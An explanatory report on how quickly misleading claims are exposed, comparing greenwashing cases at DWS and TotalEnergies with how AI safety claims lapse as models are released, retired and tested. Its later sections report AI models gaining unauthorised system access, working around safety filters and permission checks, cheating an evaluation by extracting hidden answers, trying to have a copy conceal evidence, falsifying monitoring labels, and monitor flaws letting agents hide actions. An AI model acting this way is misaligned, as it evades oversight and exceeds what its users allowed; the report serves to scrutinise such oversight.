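These details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of DWS Investment Management Americas, Inc* (2023), a settlement order by the American securities regulator. Some senior portfolio managers had not heard of the policy or were unsure whether it applied to them. In late 2020 DWS's own staff sampled that year's research notes and found that only about 54 per cent of notes on shares, and 21 per cent of notes on bonds and similar investments, mentioned ESG criteria. Analysts could have considered ESG without mentioning it, but DWS had no way of knowing. DWS left both the policy and the interview online.

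Desiree Fixler joined DWS in 2020 and became its head of sustainability. Morningstar reports that DWS dismissed her in March 2021, that she voiced her concerns publicly in August and that she lost her case in a Frankfurt labour court. Investigators in the United States and Germany followed up her allegations. Hetzner (2022) reported at the end of May 2022 that about 50 officials had raided the offices of Deutsche Bank and DWS. According to AFP's *Deutsche Bank asset manager DWS fined 25 mn euros for 'greenwashing'* (2025), DWS's chief executive, Asoka Woehrmann, stepped down that June, saying the allegations had become a "burden".

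The SEC announced its $19 million penalty in September 2023. DWS said in its *Statement following U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission Settlements* that the faults lay in "historic" processes and marketing that it had since addressed. This was partly true. It had added an ESG section to its research template in September 2021, a month after Fixler spoke publicly, and revised the policy in October. But German prosecutors found that its misleading advertising ran from about mid-2020 to the end of January 2023, according to Private Banker International. If so, DWS kept overstating its record for about 17 months after Fixler's public accusation.

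DWS also said the SEC's order made clear that the company had not intended to defraud anyone. But the SEC had used legal provisions that require only negligence, so it did not have to decide what anyone intended. When the Frankfurt prosecutors fined DWS €25 million in April 2025, the company again described the problem as past. It told dpa-AFX (2025), a German financial news service, that its marketing had sometimes been exuberant and that it had already improved its documentation and controls.

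### TotalEnergies' climate ambition

In May 2021 the oil company Total renamed itself TotalEnergies and launched a large publicity campaign, telling consumers of its ambition to reach carbon neutrality by 2050 and to be a major player in the energy transition. Three campaign groups, Greenpeace France, Friends of the Earth France and Notre Affaire à Tous, produced a court officer's record of the company's online messages from 20 January 2022, and sued on 2 March. The court heard the case in June 2025 and ruled on 23 October.

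TotalEnergies argued that "ambition" expressed a wish and could not be a commitment. It said that carbon neutrality had no single definition and that no law or scientific consensus obliged a company to stop investing in fossil fuels immediately. It also argued that consumers choose their energy mainly on price, citing a survey it had commissioned (Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, 2025).

The court could rule on the claim without predicting whether TotalEnergies would be carbon neutral in 2050. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Jugement Greenpeace, Les amis de la Terre et Notre Affaire à Tous* (2025) explains that a consumer would understand the promise to mean that the company was following scientific advice based on the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. That advice was to reduce fossil-fuel production immediately. TotalEnergies was increasing its oil and gas production and had not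 told consumers that it was using its own scenario, so the claim was misleading when the company made it.

The victory was narrow, as the court found only three of 44 disputed communications misleading, according to Jones Day's *Paris Judicial Court Dismisses Most of NGOs' Claims Against TotalEnergies* (2025). Osborne Clarke's *Communication on carbon neutrality ambitions Challenges and risk* (2025) explains that the law on misleading commercial practices covered the website where consumers could sign up for energy, but not the group's corporate website and social media posts about its name and strategy, which had no direct link to sales. The court also dismissed the complaints about natural gas and biofuels. It ordered the company to withdraw the misleading claim, publish the ruling on its sales website and pay the groups damages, which came to €8,000 according to Mongabay's *TotalEnergies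 Found Guilty of Greenwashing by Paris Court* (2025).

TotalEnergies told the court that it had deleted most of the disputed messages since the groups sued, and argued that orders to remove them no longer served any purpose. The 2050 claim was still current, because its target date was 25 years away. The day after the ruling, TotalEnergies (2025) announced that it would not appeal and would replace three paragraphs with a factual account of what it had done so far. It stressed that the court had rejected the complaints about its 2021 renaming campaign. If the lag is measured instead from the court officer's record of the website in January 2022, it was three years and nine months.

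### What speeds up exposure and what slows it down

The delays had different causes. DWS kept its shortcomings private for two years and seven months after it posted its policy, and the SEC took another two years after Fixler spoke to publish proof. The campaign groups sued TotalEnergies only ten months after the company's campaign began, but waited more than three and a half years for a ruling. Secrecy caused little of that wait. The case depended on what a published claim meant and whether the company's oil and gas plans contradicted it, so a quicker leak or a better test would hardly have helped.

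Measurements exposed Volkswagen quickly because a car emits nitrogen oxides whenever someone drives it. Exxon's claims could also be tested by measurement, but only after years of warming. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, its scientists estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable in about 2000, give or take five years. Until then, a company could truthfully say that nobody had detected it. The earliest dated Exxon denial in the table's evidence is from 1997, two years after the international panel announced that it could detect a human effect on the climate.

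An insider can speed up exposure when outsiders have nothing to measure. Fixler's accusation gave investigators a reason to ask DWS for documents that no customer would have seen. But she made it after DWS had dismissed her. A regulator also had to prove the accusation, and without the internal sample of research notes, it would have had only her word against the company's.

Wording also affects how easily a claim can be disproved. DWS's statement that "every" investment team used its tool was easier to disprove than its claim to be a leader in ESG, because a single exception would have been enough. The Paris judges would not search TotalEnergies' messages for ones that merely gave the impression of a strategy in line with the Paris Agreement, because that complaint was too imprecise for the company to answer. Vagueness therefore made the company's claims harder for consumers to check and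 harder to challenge in court.

The European Union has since tried to make distant promises easier to check. Its 2024 directive on consumer protection treats a claim about future environmental performance as misleading unless the company has a detailed, realistic plan with measurable targets, dated milestones and regular checks by an independent expert. A company that advertises neutrality by 2050 without such a plan could therefore be breaking the rules already, and its critics would not have to wait until 2050 to prove it.

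Companies that can easily change their claims can say sooner that they have put things right. TotalEnergies deleted web pages while its case was under way and DWS revised its research template, but Volkswagen could not correct its fault as easily because it had hundreds of thousands of cars on the road. The changes did not spare TotalEnergies or DWS a finding, because regulators and judges were examining what the companies had told people at the time. The SEC did take DWS's improvements into account when it accepted the settlement, so correcting a fault before it was proven still helped the company.

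## How quickly AI models are replaced and which safety claims lapse with them

An AI developer can switch off a model for its customers on a date it chooses, which Volkswagen could not do with its diesel cars. Before then, the model has usually been overtaken as the most capable one available, often within weeks of its release, and replaced as its developer's newest, often within a few months. Some safety claims lapse at one of these three points, but others still apply after the model is switched off.

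### Time as the most capable model

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines models' scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It can therefore compare models released years apart, even after the newer ones have reached top marks on the older tests.

On this index, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

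GPT-4's year-long lead may be an outlier. The Decoder points out that GPT-4 was far ahead of its rivals at launch, so the length of its lead partly reflects how long they took to catch up. The seven-week median covers the whole period since early 2024, so it cannot show whether leads are still getting shorter.

Some of the leads are also too small to mean much. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index from internal test results. In July 2026 it gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 162.1 and Claude Mythos 5 161.3, and called the two statistically indistinguishable. By September it had recalculated them as 160.7 and 159.5. Epoch's scores also change, because it refits the whole index as it adds models and tests. Globaia notes that earlier scores can shift by a few points.

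A rival's release may draw away buyers who always want the best model, but it does not make anything in the existing model's system card out of date.

### Time until the developer's next release

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists the earliest date on which the company might retire each model it sells. The dates for Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 are 28 May, 30 June, 24 July and 1 September 2027, each exactly a year after the date of the model's system card. If Anthropic applies the same rule to its other models, subtracting a year from a model's earliest retirement date gives its release date.

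On that reading, Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, Opus 4.7 on 16 April, Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The gaps range from 42 to 73 days and average 60. Across all its model lines, Anthropic had nine release dates between 28 May and 9 November 2026, about three weeks apart on average.

Other developers move at a similar pace. The dates in the full names of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are 98 days apart. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026 and Gemini 3.6 Flash by late July, according to a chronology in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026), a paper on how fast AI research goes out of date.

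A new release does not always replace the developer's best model, because developers sell several lines at once. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it wrote that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had launched in June. Opus 5 replaced Opus 4.8, but customers who wanted Anthropic's most capable model had no reason to switch from Fable 5.

### Time until retirement

Retirement is the easiest of the three to measure because developers announce the date. The table counts from the date in each model's full name, which is usually the release date or a few days earlier. The OpenAI dates apply only to its API, through which other companies' software uses its models.

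| Model | Date in its name | Retirement date | Approximate life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
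| GPT-4 (first version) | 14 March 2023 | 26 March 2026 | 36 months |
| GPT-4o (first version) | 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 29 months |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 17 months |

Anthropic has retired, or set a date to retire, all eleven Claude models dated between February 2024 and September 2025. Their median life is 14 months. The small, cheap Haiku 3 lasted longest, at 25 months, but none of the five newest has a life of more than 14 months. Anthropic now appears to keep a model for a year and withdraw it soon afterwards.

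OpenAI keeps models in its API for longer, though their lifespans also seem to be shrinking. The decline looks steeper than it is because the table includes recent models only if OpenAI has already decided to retire them. Preview models can be retired much sooner. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a preview in February 2025 and shut it down that July, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

Anthropic and OpenAI both give customers notice before retiring a model. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. It gave users of Opus 3 about six months, but users of Opus 4.1 only 61 days. OpenAI promises at least six months for its main models and three for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. It gave six months for GPT-5, but on 14 October 2026 it announced that the remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would close on 14 January 2027, three months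 later. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice when safety or compliance requires it, but OpenAI cited neither reason in that announcement.

Outsiders can sometimes still use a model after its developer retires it. Amazon and Google also sell Claude models on their own platforms and set their own retirement dates for them. OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity to keep using a model it has shut down. Either arrangement could let a researcher test a retired model, but neither gives researchers in general a right to do so. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need "for ongoing and comparative studies", and has promised to preserve its old models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

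People who use the ChatGPT app have less control than companies that use the API. The API includes chat variants that are close to the app's versions, and OpenAI retires these sooner. It removed "chatgpt-4o-latest" in February 2026, eleven months before the date it later set for the last dated versions of GPT-4o. It set a July 2026 end date for GPT-5.1's chat variant, about eight months after the date in GPT-5.1's name, while the main GPT-5.1 model stays in the API until April 2027. These dates apply only to the API, and a company can change the model in its own app without waiting for them.

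### How a product name can hide a change of model

The name a customer sees may refer to several models. OpenAI sold three dated versions of GPT-4o, from May, August and November 2024, and gave the first an earlier shutdown date than the others. Developers can also request "gpt-4" without a date, and OpenAI chooses which dated version they get. A name ending in "latest" likewise lets the provider change the model behind it.

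Iacono explains that consumer product labels such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot may not correspond to any stable model. A product can send different requests to different models, so two people using it on the same day may get answers from different models. Anthropic reported that a request to Fable 5 could be passed to Opus 4.8 if it set off safeguards. Someone who tested how Fable 5 responds to dangerous requests might therefore have been testing Opus 4.8 without realising it.

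A company can also change a product without changing its model, by rewriting the model's standing instructions, giving it a search tool, or altering the filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic (2026) had to update its June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because some concerns in it applied only to an earlier version of the safeguards. One model can also have two names. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to everyone with strict safeguards and Mythos 5.1 to vetted customers with looser ones.

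These practices have ordinary commercial reasons, but they make safety claims harder to test. If a newspaper reports that ChatGPT gave a teenager dangerous advice, the company can truthfully reply that it has since changed the model, and readers cannot tell whether the change fixed the fault. A researcher who recorded only the product's name cannot prove which system card applied. Iacono therefore recommends recording the exact model, the date, how the tester accessed it, its instructions and its tools, and attributing each result to a particular version on a particular day.

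### What ends a safety claim

Whether a claim lapses when a model does depends on what the claim is about.

| Safety claim | Example | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Test score for one model | Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a virology test | The developer retires the model or someone changes the test |
| Claim about a safeguard | Fable 5's filters block users from hunting for security flaws in source code | The developer changes the safeguard |
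| Tendency shared by a model family | Claude models occasionally work around restrictions to finish a task | Training removes the tendency, which only tests of newer models can establish |
| Company policy or pledge | OpenAI gives six months' notice before retiring a main model | The company fulfils, breaks or withdraws it |

Test scores are the most fragile safety claims. In July, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on a test whose questions about viruses include images. By September, Anthropic had updated the test to support newer models' settings, and the order had reversed, with Opus 5 at 0.55 and Mythos 5 at 0.59. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, which is reasonable, since both models far exceed the human experts' average of 0.221. But because a score depends on the test as well as the model, a researcher who gets a different figure a few months later has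 not necessarily shown that the developer made a false claim.

A new model can keep an older model's safeguards or change them. Anthropic used Fable 5's cyber filters on Opus 5, except that it let Opus 5 users look for security flaws in source code. Anyone who got past the shared filters on Fable 5 would therefore have had good reason to try the same method on Opus 5. In September Anthropic also allowed source-code searches on Fable 5.1. A June statement about what Fable's filters blocked was then wrong about Fable 5.1, although Fable 5 was still on sale.

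A claim that a whole family of models shares a tendency is harder for a developer to escape by releasing a new model, because it is less tied to any one model. But the claim needs new evidence with each release, since the new model may not share the tendency.

Pledges are not tied to a particular model. OpenAI's promise of six months' notice applied to GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and anyone can check whether the company kept it by comparing dates. A company can also withdraw a pledge without retiring a model, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

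Iacono proposes a similar classification for academic research on AI, based on an audit of 40 studies. Claims about what a model can do or how it ranks are highly sensitive to major new releases. Claims about how a product behaves, such as which requests it refuses, are highly sensitive to changes in the product or the company's policy. Claims about patterns of error vary in sensitivity, because a newer model may make fewer mistakes but still make the same kind. Effects on people and institutions, such as whether users trust a system, often change more slowly.

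This classification is an unvalidated proposal. Iacono calls it a reporting aid and warns against treating it as an expiry schedule. He classified the studies alone, with no second researcher to check his decisions, and used GPT-5.6 to help find and compare sources and draft the paper in two days. He says future work should test whether different reviewers would classify the same claims consistently. He designed the classification for scientists who want to know whether a finding still holds, and it has no category for a company's promise about its own conduct. It is still useful here because it separates a model's score from its pattern of errors, and a company that reports a better score may not have changed the pattern.

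### Claims that a new model inherits

Developers often assess a new model by comparing it with an older one, so they may still rely on a claim about the older model after its successor appears. Anthropic's assessment of Opus 5's ability to help make biological weapons is an example.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 assesses whether the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. On automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic had already decided that Mythos 5 fell short of that threshold, so it ran only automated tests on Opus 5, without expert probing or trials with human participants.

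Because the automated scores were so close, Anthropic needed other evidence that Opus 5 was the weaker model. It had asked both models to plan a 24-hour, $10,000 project to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in the other, because it got stuck checking its own work. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was less capable than Mythos 5 in this field and so did not cross the threshold either.

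The reasoning is sensible, but it depends on the claim about Mythos 5 and on three runs of one experiment, which Anthropic admits it has not carried out at scale. If an outsider proved that Anthropic had underestimated Mythos 5, the finding would also weaken the claim about Opus 5, even if Mythos 5 had already been retired.

Critics had already objected to this kind of inheritance. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic wrote no new risk report for Opus 4.8 because it considered the model no advance on the earlier Mythos Preview. The post argues that some of the company's reassurances go further than its evidence, partly because other AI models judged Opus 4.8's behaviour and partly because a model may recognise that it is being tested. It does not accuse Anthropic of releasing an unsafe model.

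### From "very low" risk to "low"

Anthropic changed its rating of alignment risk soon after releasing Opus 5. Alignment risk is the risk that a model causes serious harm by acting in ways its developer did not intend, rather than by helping a malicious user.

The company had long described the risk in much the same words. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called the risk from its models on sale in summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". A later report on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 called it "very low but not negligible". The company used "very low" again in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 in May and its *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 in June. On 24 July, it wrote that its assessment was unchanged for Opus 5.

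From the spring of 2026, Anthropic added that the risk was higher than for models before Mythos Preview, but it kept the same label instead of moving to the next one on its scale. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi argues that the models' abilities are growing faster than the techniques for controlling them, and that the absence of a disaster so far is only modest evidence of safety.

Six days after the Opus 5 card, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' cyber safeguards had been deliberately switched off, and a faulty set-up in an outside company's testing environment had let them reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that Britain's AI Security Institute reported another case on 4 August, in which testers had deliberately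 given Mythos 5 internet access and it took a series of unauthorised actions online.

Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its next risk report, published on 14 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026). It repeated the rating on 1 September in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, where it explained that the incidents had made it less certain, although it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating for the models in the August report.

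Anthropic presented the change as one step, from "very low" to "low", but it may have been larger. In July it rated the risk of "significantly harmful outcomes" that misaligned actions substantially enabled, and in September the risk of "catastrophic harm". Catastrophes are only some of the harmful outcomes, so if both phrases are exact, the rating worsened by more than one step. The July phrase was probably loose, because Anthropic's earlier reports on the same risk were also about catastrophes. Anthropic attached no probability to "very low" or "low" when it set out the two ratings, so an outsider cannot check the size of the change or prove that either rating was wrong.

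Anthropic's June card for Fable 5 described the risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body, until Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June. A reader who compared only the summaries from early June and September would have thought that the risk rating had not changed.

The August report also did not formally cover Opus 5. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that the report covered models up to 15 July, nine days before Opus 5 came out. The September rating, however, was for "our models" as a whole, which by then included Opus 5.

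Anthropic's claim that the risk was "very low" therefore lasted 21 days after the Opus 5 card, counting to the August report, or 39 days counting to the September card. The claim ended because the company learned more about how its models behaved and revised its assessment of all of them, not because Opus 5 was replaced. Opus 5 remained the newest Opus model until 22 September, and Anthropic has said it will not retire the model before 24 July 2027. A customer who had read the Opus 5 card in July would have had to look for the change in a 186-page risk report or in the card for another model.

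None of this proves that Anthropic lied in July. The rating was a judgement, and the company revised it after publishing unwelcome evidence. Proving deception would require evidence that the people who wrote the card knew about the incidents, or had good reason to doubt the rating, when they published it.

### Whether a weakness recurs in the next model

The incidents are also evidence that the problem recurs, since models from at least two releases broke into systems or took other unauthorised action during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. That search missed some, and in August Anthropic found a fourth, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The British institute's case involved Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June.

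This evidence has two weaknesses. The testers had asked the models to attack computers and had switched off their safeguards, so the incidents may reflect careless testing more than how the models behave for ordinary customers. Anthropic also searched for incidents only where it believed a model could have reached the internet, so it did not establish how often each model would cause one under the same conditions. A few cases cannot show whether Mythos 5 was better or worse than Opus 4.6.

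Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use offers a closer comparison. Anthropic found that Opus 5 occasionally tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions to finish a task. An early version, accidentally logged out of a service, tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Such attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses, about as often as with Mythos 5. Anthropic later found Mythos 5.1 working around filters and faulty permission checks, sometimes by exaggerating what the user had allowed, again in fewer than 0.01 per cent of responses. An outside partner also saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw to read files beyond its test environment, which Anthropic rated a low-severity incident.

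The same tendency appeared in three models that Anthropic released between June and September 2026. The rate was tiny each time, and the models were apparently trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing aims of their own. But "fewer than 0.01 per cent" is a ceiling, so the actual rate could have risen or fallen a lot from one model to the next. The figures also come from Anthropic, and no one else can see its staff's conversations.

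Overconfidence also persisted. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic staff found that Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts even when it could easily have checked them, and experts who tested the model's scientific reasoning saw some of the same misplaced confidence as in earlier models.

Other weaknesses improved or worsened from one release to the next. Opus 5 scored better than Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 on an automated audit of its behaviour, and Anthropic described it as its most aligned model so far. Five and a half weeks later, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on the same kind of audit and was somewhat more likely to help people misuse it, but it was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit instructions or claim falsely that it had finished a job. Customers could not have predicted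 from the release dates which improvements and faults would carry over to the newer model.

Some faults appear in models from more than one company. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring other AI systems, and coached whistleblowers. If rival companies' models share a fault, the cause may be methods the companies all use, and one company's next release is less likely to remove it. But case studies are chosen because something went wrong, so they cannot show how common the fault is.

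The best evidence of recurrence would come from an outsider who ran the same test on both the old model and the new one. Iacono suggests a smaller version, in which researchers rerun a few cases on each successor, chosen from the hardest items, the most serious failures and those near an important threshold. He adds that nobody yet knows whether such a sample would predict the result of the full test.

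Developers leave outsiders time to compare a model with its successor. Opus 4.1 superseded Opus 4 in August 2025, but Anthropic kept Opus 4 available until June 2026, so outsiders could test both for about ten months. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 should overlap for at least as long. A researcher who finds a fault in Opus 5 late in 2026 can therefore check for it in Opus 5.5, and if it recurs, Anthropic cannot dismiss the finding by saying it has already replaced the faulty model.

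## How long outside testing of a new model takes

Outsiders can check a model before its successor is released only if they start early enough, and the developer usually decides when they start. In 2026, testers who had access before launch could publish on launch day. Reviews of a company's risk reports and internal safeguards took between five weeks and nearly four months. Anthropic was releasing a new Opus model about every 60 days, so the more thorough checks often came out after the company had released another model.

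### From agreement to publication

Outside testers need a developer's consent to access an unreleased model. Developers give it voluntarily, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, and they can ask for secrecy in return. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard non-disclosure agreement.

The developer then gives the testers access to the model. It chooses which version they test, how much of the model's workings they see and how many requests they can send. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI supplied the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and another without the usual guardrails. OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers.

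Testers run the tests and analyse the results themselves, though a cap on requests can slow the testing, and the analysis grows with the amount of material. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. They had so much to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they admitted was significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all.

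The developer may review the draft before publication. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that the staff would check only for confidential information, and says it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

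A developer can therefore delay a test at the start by withholding access, and at the end by withholding approval. Testers who wait until a model is on sale avoid both problems. METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025 without the companies' involvement. But these testers cannot start until the model is released, and they cannot test a version without guardrails if the developer keeps the model's weights private.

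### Less time before release

In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single access point with other testers, and they reached its usage cap before they could run large or thorough tests.

Testing windows had always varied, from no access before release to more than 20 working days. The testers who spoke to Axios about testing time were anonymous, and Axios did not report how many had lost time or on which models. Their accounts show that some windows had shrunk, but not how much shorter the typical window had become.

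Tests were also becoming more expensive as models improved. A client had asked Chris Canal, who runs the model evaluation company EquiStamp, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test. Canal said that building it responsibly would require buying information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed the short windows, limited access and high costs on the voluntary arrangement. Testers who rely on a company's goodwill "have to stay on their good side", he said. A tester who publicly complains about a four-day window may not be given one next time.

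Testers who hurry can reach wrong conclusions as well as incomplete ones. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI had early access and continued testing after the release. It found two new security flaws but at first thought attackers could not use them. After further analysis, it found a way to combine them with another kind of attack, and the combination worked about half the time. The public learned of this work from OpenAI, which published *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* in September 2025.

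Testers can gain time by doing most of their work on an earlier version of the model. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early versions since GPT-4. But the developer continues to train the model, and nobody has settled how similar the early and final versions must be for a result on one to hold for the other.

### Tests that kept up

METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. R&D World reports that OpenAI gave the model to a group of "trusted partners" on the same day. The public release followed on 9 July, so most customers could read an independent check 13 days before they could use the model. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol dated 9 July. Apollo, which specialises in testing whether models deceive their developers, compared the model with recent OpenAI models and pre-release versions.

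METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organization's model evaluations by date. METR published its evaluation of GPT-4o in August 2024, 86 days after the date in the model's full name, and its evaluation of Claude 3.7 in April 2025, after 44 days. For OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, the lag was zero. METR worked with the developer on all five evaluations. The list cannot show how often developers refused access or how many tests METR abandoned.

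Speed did not guarantee a useful answer. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

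| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Customers therefore got an independent opinion quickly, but some of the evidence for it came from OpenAI itself.

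METR had also focused on what the model could do, not on whether it would misbehave. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught these, but worried that with more training, models might get better at avoiding detection. It wrote that an ordinary pre-release test could not settle this, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

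### Three months to report on OpenAI's monitoring

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had such access at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from each tested the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents for misbehaviour. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the computers they used stayed in the building.

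The outside testers found several weaknesses that OpenAI had not known about. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, and another might have let OpenAI's Codex agents bypass security limits and act with all of their users' permissions.

The two organisations published a summary on 22 October, 93 days after their three weeks of testing began and 72 days after it ended. Some delay was sensible, since publishing a way round a monitoring system before the company has repaired it would be reckless. The writing and OpenAI's review must also have taken time, but the wait was still more than three times as long as the testing.

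The researchers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. By October, readers therefore knew that the system had been weak in July but had only OpenAI's word that it was now better.

OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently reveal whether it had. They said they expected more openness in future.

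The finding was still relevant in October because a monitoring system, unlike a model's test score, carries over from one model to the next. METR had done a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic and published it on 26 March, according to METR's list of its work. That exercise also found new weaknesses, so OpenAI was not unusual in having them.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR also published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The table compares the date of each review with the release of the next Opus model after those the report covered, using release dates inferred from Anthropic's retirement schedule.

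| Review published | Models covered | Next Opus model | Review relative to that release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Models on sale in summer 2025 | Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 27 days before |
| 12 March 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | 35 days before |
| 8 May 2026 | Opus 4.6 and weaker models | Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | 22 days after |
| 20 October 2026 | Models up to 15 July 2026 | Opus 5, 24 July 2026 | 88 days after |
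| 5 November 2026 | Models up to 15 July 2026 | Opus 5, 24 July 2026 | 104 days after |

Anthropic, not the reviewers, caused part of the delay in the last two rows, because it published the August report three weeks after Opus 5 came out.

The reviews also differed in depth. For the March review, METR saw an unredacted report. It reviewed the 11 February version and then a 3 March revision, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their October review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. METR changed some wording but no conclusions.

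In its May review, METR objected to Anthropic's reasoning for claiming that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. METR (2026) found that a staff survey Anthropic had relied on was too small and vaguely worded to provide much evidence, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". From the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion only because of evidence that had emerged since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

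In this case the delay helped the reviewers, because three months of use had provided evidence that did not exist on release day. But anyone who relied on the February report was relying on an argument that METR considered inadequate, and had to wait until May to find out.

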